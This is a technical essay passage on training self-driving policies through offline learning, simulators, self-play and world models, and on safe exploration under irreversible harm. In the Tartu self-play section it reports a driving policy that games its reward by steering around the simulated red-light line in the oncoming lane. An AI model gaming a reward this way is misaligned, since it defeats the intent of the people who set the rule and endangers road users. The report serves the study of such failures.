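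The failed attempts were harmless because a scripted program made them in simulation. On the road, somebody would have to make the mistakes the learner learns from. Ordinary drivers already make plenty, and logging those mistakes adds no new danger, but drivers rarely make the ones an unfinished network would make.

### Logs and driverless cars

Levine, Kumar and colleagues had driving in mind when they wrote their 2020 tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They hoped offline methods would turn large sets of recordings into policies without dangerous trials. They also took the popularity of simulators in robotics and driving as a sign of how poorly these methods worked, since developers who could learn directly from logs would often not need to build a detailed simulator. At the time, they knew of no useful condition on a log that would guarantee a near-optimal policy, but the pessimism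 results have since provided some.

A year later, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote that the use of offline reinforcement learning in robotics, driving and healthcare was still limited. That description is now five years old and doesn't show whether road vehicles use such methods today.

### Matching a driver and beating every alternative

A computer with fast reactions might be able to follow a truck safely at five meters on the highway, saving fuel and road space. No sensible driver does this, so logs of good driving don't show how it turns out. Unless developers can predict the result from physics or a trusted simulator, they have to let some car try it if they want a guarantee of the best possible policy, although the learner doesn't have to be the one that explores.

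A developer who only wants a car to match a good driver doesn't need to know what would have happened at five meters. The car keeps the distance that the driver keeps, and the outcome at five meters doesn't affect the imitation gap. The car may still need practice where it sees less than the driver or can't copy them exactly, but it doesn't have to test actions just because they might turn out better.

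A goal between these two is to drive better than the individual drivers in the log. A log of many drivers may show one who merges well and another who brakes early for pedestrians. Under the conditions above, an offline learner can combine these skills and drive better than either driver, without trying anything that nobody in the log has tried. This could be enough for a developer who wants fewer crashes than human drivers have, but a better policy might still exist.

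## Moving the trials into simulation

According to Premise 2, a learner can get data from the states its own policy reaches only by driving in the real world. Researchers have tried for years to get this data without real-world driving. In *ADAPS*, Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019) wanted a car to learn from its accidents, but on a real road every round of training would have meant another accident. They let the driving network crash in a three-dimensional simulator instead. A second program worked out how the car could have avoided each accident and turned the safe paths into training data.

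### What a simulator has to supply

A simulator can replace environment access if it takes the learner's actions and returns the states that would follow on a real road, including what other people do. If the learner cuts in front of a cyclist, the simulated cyclist should brake or swerve about as often as a real one would.

Reward-matching methods such as GAIL need only expert demonstrations and a simulator. In *SHAIL*, Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022) used a method of this type, without querying an expert, to teach a simulated car to drive through roundabouts.

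DAgger also needs expert labels, which a person can supply safely from a desk and a planning program can supply much faster. ALICE can use old recordings instead. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and collisions are easy to score in a simulator because it tracks the position of every object.

### How the simulator's errors add up

Let P be the true probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, and let P̂ be the simulator's. The *total variation distance* between P and P̂ is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If this distance is at most ε, we can pair real and simulated outcomes so that they differ with probability at most ε. Here ε measures the simulator's error per step, not the clone's.

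Now run one policy on the road and in the simulator, from the same starting state. Until the first mismatch, both runs pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. The chance that the first mismatch comes right after step t is at most ε, and from then on the runs can differ by at most one point on each of the H − t remaining steps. If Ĵ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in the simulator, then

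|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σ ε(H − t) = εH(H − 1)/2 ≈ H²ε/2.

With ε = 0.0001, the simulator goes wrong about once every 17 minutes. About 6% of one-minute runs contain a mismatch, which affects 300 steps on average, so the policy's value can be wrong by 18 of 600 steps. For a two-minute run, it can be wrong by 72 of 1,200. The classical bound for cloning follows the same reasoning, except that the policy's errors compound there, and the model's errors compound here.

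The simulator's estimate can be 18 steps too low for the expert and 18 steps too high for the learner, so a learner that matches the expert perfectly in the simulator may be 36 steps behind on the road.

If mistakes are repairable, the bound greatly overstates the error. If landing in the wrong state never reduces the policy's future reward by more than ten steps' worth, the value is wrong by at most 600 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.6 steps. Total variation is also a strict measure for continuous states. A simulator that places every car a millimeter from its true position has a distance of 1 at every step, even if the millimeter makes no difference.

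But the calculation also assumes that ε is small in every state the policy reaches. A simulator learned from recordings may be accurate in the middle of the lane and badly wrong on the shoulder, where nobody drove. Training can make this worse, since a learner that searches for high scores will also find maneuvers that score well only because the simulator is wrong. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that training inside a learned model makes the result sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias.

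A simulator also can't supply facts that nobody has collected. One built only from recordings of the main road can't reliably predict whether the car fits through the underpass.

### What goes wrong off the recorded path

Simulators differ mainly in what determines the behavior of everyone else on the road.

| Simulator | Source of other road users' behavior | Typical error when the learner leaves the recorded path |
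|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | The recording itself | Nobody reacts, so a recorded car may drive into a learner that has slowed down |
| Hand-built simulator | Rules written by programmers | Drivers do only what the rules provide for, and may get stuck or swerve for no reason |
| Learned traffic | Policies trained on recordings or by driving among copies of themselves | Simulated drivers may follow conventions that real drivers don't share |
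| World model | A network trained on video and the car's movements | Errors in the generated images build up from frame to frame |

Many simulators combine these. For example, a developer may replay some of the recorded cars and control the rest with simple rules. The rules often come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead.

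### Training among recorded cars

The easiest way to fill a simulated road with human drivers is to replay their recorded movements. Replay assumes that the car's actions do not influence anything around it, as Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) state explicitly in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*. Under this assumption, a computer can work out from a log how every possible maneuver would have gone, since only the learner's own movement changes. Their policy still drove well in CARLA, a hand-built simulator where other cars do react, and ranked first on the simulator's public leaderboard at the time, with 40 times less data.

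In *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) ran DAgger using recordings of traffic at roundabouts, intersections and merging lanes. Their clone controlled one car while all the others followed their recorded paths. A planning program replaced the human expert. Because the recording fixed where every other car would go, the planner could use those future positions to find a path without a collision.

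One round of driving produced over half a million frames, and labeling them all would have taken weeks. So in one version of the method, the planner labeled only the frames shortly before each crash. In another, a second network picked out the moments when the clone drove least like the expert. After ten rounds, success rates in the seven test scenes had risen from 39–77% to 81–93%.

The car had almost stopped hitting curbs by then, but it still hit other cars. Yin and colleagues attribute this partly to the replay. In one typical failure, a recorded car ran into the learner from behind, whereas a real driver would probably have braked. The planner that serves as the expert also has information that the learner and real drivers lack, namely where every other car will be in three seconds.

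Researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, used replay on a much larger scale. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) worked with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. They trained a policy to maximize

expected reward + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded actions),

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward only penalized getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. Where the recordings show what a driver does, imitation guides the policy. Where they don't, the reward takes over.

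To find difficult cases, the team trained a classifier to predict which pieces would lead to a collision or near miss when a planning program drove them again in simulation. The failure rates below are the shares of runs in which the car hit something or left the road. All four methods trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Method | Hardest 1% of cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% |
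| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% |

On the hardest cases, the combined method failed 38% less often than imitation with practice. On all cases together it did slightly worse, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also drove more hesitantly, covering 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 97% for imitation with practice.

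Lu and colleagues also classified 40 failures of each of these two methods. In 15 of the combined method's failures, but only 6 of the other method's, a replayed car hit the learner because the learner was no longer where the human driver had been. So the more a policy departs from the recorded driver, the more of its measured failures may be simulator errors. Replay could also hide real failures, because replayed drivers can't panic when the learner does something odd, as real drivers might.

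### Driving among copies of itself

In *self-play*, the learner's own policy also controls the other vehicles, so all the simulated vehicles react to one another and improve together. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple used self-play on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, gives each vehicle the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, which makes it fast enough to simulate 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors.

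The training worked roughly as follows:

1. The simulator places up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on one of eight artificial maps and gives each a destination.
2. One network controls them all, but each gets its own size and its own reward weights. Some drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.
3. No vehicle knows the others' weights or destinations, so the network has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbors.
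4. The network trains on everyone's experience by reinforcement learning, skipping up to 80% of the data because nothing instructive happens in it.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in under ten days, at less than $5 per million kilometers. After the first hundred million decisions, the simulated vehicles still drove out of their lanes and crashed. They mastered many of the harder skills only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometers. No one could let an unfinished policy crash that much on a public road.

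The finished policy had seen no human driving, yet it beat the previous best results on three standard tests, two of them built from recordings of real traffic. On the largest of these, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and found that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In more than half, the benchmark's rule-driven cars had caused the crash, for example by swerving into the policy's car. Most of the rest began with the policy's car already touching something.

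The policy drove over 3 million kilometers between incidents when all the other vehicles on the road were copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers. But they had set every simulated vehicle to prioritize safety and reduced the random disturbances, so the two figures come from different traffic conditions. They say that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world before working out how to transfer them.

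Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since reported, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, that they matched Gigaflow's benchmark performance with open-source code on a single graphics processor. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) replaces local recordings with self-play on a map of the new city.

### Conventions that people don't share

Copies of a driving policy that train together can develop habits that work perfectly among themselves but badly among people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) shows this in detail. The team wants a self-play policy to drive in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained theirs on a precise map of the city with 436 kilometers of lanes.

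In 63 staged situations, one vehicle on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behavior in only one case. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without learning who goes first. A human driver on the side road, or one following the vehicle on the main road, would not expect that vehicle to yield suddenly.

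The policy did worse with pedestrians. When somebody was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped 39% of the time. When somebody was already crossing, it stopped 14% of the time, drove past behind them 71%, and drove across in front of them 15%. The only part of the reward that concerned pedestrians was the penalty for hitting an object.

The policy also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. In the simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and the policy loses points for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others arose because simulators differed in when they counted a car as having entered on red.

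Adding human data can bring a policy closer to human habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on only 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of test scenarios with rule-driven traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations lowered the rate to 16.8%, but three hours did not lower it further (21.8%). Adding maps reduced collisions far more than adding demonstrations did. With 50,000 maps, self-play without demonstrations caused collisions in 3.8% of scenarios.

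Researchers disagree about how closely a policy should follow human behavior. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and rewards its policy for acting the way a model of human drivers would. *TerraZero* (2026) argues against imitation losses because they tie a policy to the recorded demonstrations, while self-play is meant to explore beyond them.

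It is also unclear how much a driving policy gains from training among copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among replayed and rule-driven cars with versions in which the policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. Across six simulated evaluations, the self-play versions had no consistent advantage.

### Simulating what the cameras see

Gigaflow gives the policy exact positions, but a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Some newer simulators therefore generate the sensor data too. The most complete account of training in such a simulator and then driving on real roads comes from comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of producing the simulated images.

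The simpler simulator takes a recorded frame, estimates how far away everything in it is, and redraws the scene from where the learner's car would be. This extends Pomerleau's shifted images by letting the learner act on what it sees. It works only within about four meters of the recorded position, the lighting in night scenes is wrong, and other cars don't react to the learner's car. The visual glitches grow with distance from the recorded path, so a network can learn to work out its position from them and steer by glitches that don't exist on a real road. To prevent this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information about each image could reach the part of the network that steers.

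The other simulator is a world model, a network trained on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of driving. It generates each new frame from the previous frames and the car's new position. Because it builds on its own output, small errors visibly compound from frame to frame, as in the derivation above. Goff and colleagues reduced this by training the network on deliberately corrupted frames.

The expert's labels come from a network that is given a short piece of the recording from a few seconds later. This piece shows where the human driver ended up, and the network plans a path back there from wherever the learner has strayed. Much as in DAgger, the driving policy trains on these plans, but it is not given the later recording.

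But the world model is given the same piece of the future, and generates scenes that lead up to it. It once turned a traffic light green to fit what came next. A simulator whose scenes always lead to a recorded good ending is poorly suited to showing the accident that a mistake would have caused. The model also understated mistakes. When Goff and colleagues moved the car half a meter sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift.

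They then tested three steering policies in a different, hand-built simulator:

| | Cloned from recordings | Trained with redrawn images | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The clone had the lowest error on recordings but was by far the worst driver. Practice in either simulator fixed this without any unfinished policy steering a real car.

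Both practiced policies then steered real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with one policy, with the system on for 48% of the distance, and 40,026 trips with the other, with the system on for 52%. So the steering was good enough for people to use for about half of their driving, with a human supervising and a conventional controller setting the speed. However, usage doesn't measure safety, and Goff and colleagues don't report how often drivers had to correct the steering or how a clone would have done on the same roads.

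Larger companies describe similar methods but give fewer measurements. NVIDIA has built OmniDreams, a world model that generates photorealistic sensor data in response to a driving policy's actions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model underlying the company's driver, its simulator and the critic that evaluates the driving. Sharing one model saves effort, but if it misrepresents a situation, all three could make the same error. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines several of the ideas above. It uses a fast simulator with camera views, fills the road with copies of the learner, and trains with a version of DAgger because reinforcement learning would need billions of steps.

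### From one simulator to another, and to the road

A policy can fail even when it is moved from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA at first, because its cars respond differently to the steering and the pedals. They solved this with *domain randomization*, varying the simulator at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on one exact version of it. They multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Goff and colleagues likewise varied how their simulated car responded, including delays in the steering and the effect of wind.

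Randomization works well for quantities engineers can list, such as friction, delay and wind. It is harder to use for people, because nobody knows the range of things a pedestrian might do when a car behaves strangely. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their collision rates are still too high for real roads. Their training also assumed perfect knowledge of every nearby object, which no real car has.

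The comma.ai trial is thus the best evidence here that training in simulation transfers to the road, but it tested only steering. The results for merging, yielding and negotiating with pedestrians come from other simulators.

### Rare events are the hardest to check

Developers want simulation most for dangerous situations that rarely happen. PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains by self-play because the interactions with the worst consequences are rare, and a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one. But this rarity also leaves few real examples to compare the simulation with.

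Rare situations provide few real cases for checking a simulator. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. A situation that comes up once per million miles would have occurred about 200 times. Even if the simulator predicted the outcome correctly every time, we could say with 95% confidence only that it is wrong in less than about 1.5% of such situations. A situation that comes up once per 100 million miles would have occurred about twice, which is too few to test the simulator well.

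World models trained on general video may help, since the internet has footage of many things that no driverless car has encountered. For this reason, Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and says it can now simulate situations its fleet never observed. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) mentions snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a scene can look convincing and still have the wrong friction between tire and snow, or drivers who brake too late, and there is no real recording to compare it with.

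Real roads still reveal failures that simulation missed, some of them in situations that aren't unusual. The Chinese trade outlet 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road, and 3,871 in June because some might drive into closed construction zones at speed.

### The first real miles

Premise 2 is too strong. The comma.ai policies learned to recover from their own mistakes without making them on a road. Gigaflow's policy learned to merge and turn across traffic by crashing in simulation, where nobody could get hurt. When a simulator is good enough for the task, a learner can use it to get data from the states its own actions lead to.

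Simulators still depend on real driving, but much of that driving can be ordinary. Comma.ai's 400,000 minutes of driving data came from recorded trips. TTNews reports that NVIDIA and Uber are collecting millions of hours of robotaxi driving to train models. Human drivers or proven policies can do this driving, so an unfinished policy doesn't have to take risks to collect the data.

People's reactions to a machine's mistakes are harder to learn this way. Recordings of human drivers show how others respond to human errors, such as drifting while looking at a phone, but not how a cyclist responds to a car that stops suddenly at a green light because of a shadow. Developers can guess at that reaction or try to reproduce it on a closed track, but they can observe it in ordinary traffic only when a machine makes the mistake there.

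Developers also have to check whether the finished policy is as good as its simulated results suggest. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a car crashes less often than once per 829,000 kilometers, the figure for human drivers above. If the crash rate is constant, the car has to drive about 2.5 million kilometers on real roads without a crash, even if its training ended long before. Deaths are much rarer than reported crashes, so showing that the car kills fewer people than human drivers do would take far more driving. After a major change to the policy, the developer might have to collect much of this evidence again.

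## Harm that cannot be undone and the limits of safe exploration

According to Premise 3, an unfinished policy on the road causes serious harm that safeguards cannot reliably prevent. Some of that harm is worse because it is irreversible.

An outcome is *irreversible* if no policy can lead from it back to the earlier situation. A *costly* outcome loses reward but leaves a way back, as when a car takes the wrong exit and arrives ten minutes late. A *forbidden* outcome breaks a rule that somebody set in advance, whatever happens next. A car that runs a red light on an empty road does something forbidden but causes no lasting damage. Killing a pedestrian is both forbidden and irreversible.

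Much of the theory leaves out irreversible outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that guarantees for exploration tend to assume *ergodicity*, which means that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. They object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Other guarantees assume that every run starts afresh, as when the racing game puts the kart back on the track, but restarting cannot undo an injury to a pedestrian.

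### Three crashes

Suppose a maneuver causes a crash with probability p, and the learner can discover this only by crashing. The chance of at least one crash in k trials is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which reaches 95% at about

k = 3/p.

Those trials cause kp crashes on average, which is about three whatever p is. The learner needs about 3,000 trials if p is one in a thousand and about 3 million if p is one in a million, so a rarer danger takes longer to discover but causes just as many crashes on average in the process.

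A learner that stops after its first crash still knows little about the risk. If that crash comes on the 3,000th trial, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 800, with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 25 crashes, because the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of crashes. The learner also has to repeat this process for every danger that it can't infer from the others.

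A learner can discover that something is dangerous without being harmed by it. People know that cliffs are dangerous without having fallen off one. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), traditional reinforcement learning for driving depends on collisions. The paper removed the collision penalty in a simulator to see what else a car could learn from. In this test, VLM-RL, an earlier method that gets its reward from a model that interprets images and text, had a collision rate of 17%, while ChatScene-PPO had 81%. A description of danger can apparently replace part of what a car would learn from crashing, though the simulated cars still crashed while learning.

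For imitation, the bounds show the least benefit from trials where harm is permanent. If some mistake is beyond repair, the recoverability constant μ approaches H. DAgger's error bound then grows as fast with the horizon as cloning's, even though the trials needed to collect its labels do the most damage. Swamy and colleagues conclude that every algorithm fails on some problems of this kind. The lane reward also understates the damage, since a fatal crash in the last second of the minute lowers the total reward by at most ten steps' worth.

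### Agents that have to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under broad assumptions, no learner, however clever, can find the best policy while avoiding disaster.

Their agent acts forever in a single world, without restarts, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value is a weighted average of its future rewards, in which the distant future counts for little. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and it can't rule out any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, its value approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This is a modest demand, because an agent that has damaged itself beyond repair can still meet it by doing as well as its damaged state allows.

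The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption: in the real world, no course of action brings the value close to its maximum forever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any course of action, such as driving at a wall for five seconds, and suppose that the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to do it.
2. Suppose the agent does it n times and then never again.
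3. Some other computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the next attempt, after which every reward is maximal forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both.
4. In that other world, the agent keeps passing up the maximum value and never approaches it. So it isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, over and over. If a course of action destroys it with probability at least q each time, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.001, its chance of survival is at most about 5% after 3,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. With probability 1, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because even a pen gives a person the ability to destroy themselves, so an agent without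 that ability can't do much else either.

The proof applies to any event, including the death of a pedestrian. If the agent keeps getting chances to cause such a death, it eventually will. A weaker form of optimality, which only requires the agent to be nearly optimal on average over time, leads to almost the same result.

The theorem doesn't specify when the harm will occur, so the agent could drive safely for a thousand years before it does. The theorem also concerns agents that take seriously the possibility that the 3,001st drive into a wall will bring a great reward. A car's developers can reasonably ignore that possibility, but then the car is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy in every world.

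Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it is sensible to stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never gives a reward. The agent starts out 50% confident that the second action will never give a reward. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, its confidence rises to 99%, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46. A Bayesian agent would choose the first action from then on and might miss the higher reward. Similarly, one of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a sufficient height, but never tested the idea.

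The paper proposes an alternative agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. It is only as safe as the mentor, who need not be especially good at the task.

### Asking instead of trying

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions such an agent has to ask. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The agent makes H decisions in a single run, without restarts, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Before acting, the agent may ask an expert what to do. It never observes how risky an action was.

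As H grows, the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the expert, while the share of decisions it asks about goes to zero. This doesn't conflict with the result of Cohen and colleagues, because the agent only has to match an expert.

To know when to ask, the agent must be able to transfer what it has learned. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If x and x′ are two situations, using the expert's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

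L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Which action is safe changes from section to section without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million decisions it will choose wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, although the expert runs no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks goes to zero, the worst-case chance of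 catastrophe goes to 1.

Their positive result adds the assumption that the expert's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. This rules out patterns that change arbitrarily across ever more sections. The algorithm then works like this:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. Now and then it asks the expert a question at random and lowers the weights of the policies that got the answer wrong.
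2. In each new situation, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights, and that candidate proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the expert, when asked, chose the same action.
4. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks, does what the expert says, and remembers the answer.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each one does. Learning keeps the number down, and the similarity check limits the harm, because even a wrong action is one that the expert chose in a similar situation. The agent uses a stricter check for longer runs, so the product goes to zero as runs get longer. It doesn't have to ask the expert too often, because each answer also covers similar situations.

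*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Even when some states are inescapable, the gap between the agent's average reward per step and the expert's goes to zero. Roughly, if the agent's mistakes lead it off the expert's path with total probability δ, it loses at most about δH in reward.

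The guarantees take effect very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, then under the 2024 bound the algorithm has to run about 4 trillion times as long to halve the share of decisions on which it needs to ask a question. The 2025 bound reduces that to about 4 million times. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting from existing recordings, which any developer of driverless cars has, could improve the bounds considerably.

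Recognizing an unfamiliar situation every time is the harder requirement, and it remains an open problem. On camera, a flooded road can look much like a wet one. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes a region around the expert's runs in advance and gives the expert control when a simulated robot strays too far from the region's center. On a road, getting an answer from a human expert also takes time. A car at 30 meters a second travels 45 meters while a driver spends a second and a half working out the answer, so the expert would have to watch the road even when the system has not requested help.

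### What a safeguard has to know first

A safeguard can also work without an expert to answer questions, by limiting what the learner tries. The main methods differ in how they define safety and in what someone must supply before training starts.

| Method | What it aims to guarantee | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring only where return is possible | The learner can get back | Beliefs about how the world responds |
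| Constrained policy optimization | Average cost stays within a budget | A measure of cost and a budget |
| Shield or safety filter | No failure, in training or afterwards | The states from which failure is avoidable, and a safe action in each |
| Barrier function | The system never leaves a safe set | The safe set and a model of how actions move the system |

Moldovan and Abbeel count an exploration plan as safe if the learner can return afterwards. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm therefore searches only some of the safe plans and may explore less than it safely could. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it still explored better than classical methods.

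A car learning in traffic needs each step to be safe as well as a way to return, since a car that has knocked somebody down can often still drive back to where it was. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both, and predicts the safety of untested ground from nearby ground. A simulated rover that used both conditions explored over 80% of the safely reachable area around a crater. When it checked only that each step was safe, it soon reached a place with no safe way onward. When it checked only that it could return, it treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely.

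Constrained policy optimization (CPO) assigns a cost to each failure and looks for the highest-reward policy whose expected total cost does not exceed a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001, a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs is acceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this permits rare catastrophes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that such constraints also tend to fail early in training.

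A *safety filter* checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that is unsafe. A *shield* does the same using a simplified model with finitely many states. The check has to cover more than the next moment. A car moving at 30 meters per second that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 56 meters to stop. If a wall is 50 meters ahead, the car hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the car inside the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

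A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the car out of the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that, with such a filter, any reinforcement learning algorithm is safe from the first step of training if the car starts inside the set. The filtered world is an ordinary learning problem in which every action has a safe effect, so existing convergence guarantees still apply. Since the filter never blocks a safe action, the best policy in the filtered world does as well as the best safe policy in the original one. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the world doesn't change.

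A *barrier function* measures how far the system is inside a safe set and is zero at the edge. In a common version, each action must leave at least a fixed share of the current margin, say 90%. A car 10 meters from the edge may come at most 1 meter closer in the next step and, if it does, at most 0.9 meters closer in the one after, so it never reaches the edge. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the learner chose.

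All such checks depend on the accuracy of the information they use. Yan and colleagues build their highway system around a safe following distance, which lets the car stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 meters per second, both can brake at 8 meters per second squared, and the car reacts after one second. The safe distance is then 30 meters. If worn tires limit the car's braking to 5 meters per second squared, it needs about 64 meters, but a filter still set to 8 will allow a gap of 30. Yan and colleagues also take the exact position of every vehicle from the CARLA simulator, and a real car can't get exact positions.

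Delays cause a similar error, because the car has moved by the time its sensor data arrive. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, develops shields that allow for this delay and tests them in the driving simulator CARLA. The thesis describes this as the first use of shields against collisions in realistic driving simulators.

### Few failures afterwards, or none on the way

A policy can be safe at the end of training after causing a great deal of harm along the way, and final results alone would not show that harm. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, measures how far each method exceeds its permitted amount of unsafe behaviour over the whole of training. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to move within a speed limit, every method was within the permitted amount at the end, but all except one had exceeded it while learning.

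Counts of violations can therefore mislead. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated robots, though not zero. In one task, the method with the most violations earned more reward because it ignored the constraint. But the paper counts violations in separate test runs after each training update, so its figures exclude any violations that occurred while the robots gathered training data.

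A guarantee of "zero violation" can exclude the early part of training. One theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a learner that first has to estimate a safe policy. During this phase it may violate the constraint in every run, and the bound on the number of runs grows with H⁴, where H is the length of the task, so a task twice as long may need up to 16 times as many. After this phase, every policy the learner runs is safe with high probability. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses barrier functions to give a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. Its learner still violates the constraint during training, though less often in the later stages, and stricter safety requirements lead to more violations.

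Some recent experiments report no unsafe steps during training. In a simulated car-racing task, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) found that an ordinary reinforcement learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well. At ten steps a second, that would be almost an hour and a half off the road. Four other methods had no unsafe steps because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator, where their mistakes did no harm. Whether their policies remain safe outside the simulator depends on how accurate it is.

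Oh and colleagues tested their filter on a small simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One version of the filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, to check that the car could still come to a safe stop. This version had no violations in five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps for the first task and 150,000 for the second. A faster version, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations but fewer than CPO or ordinary reinforcement learning. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

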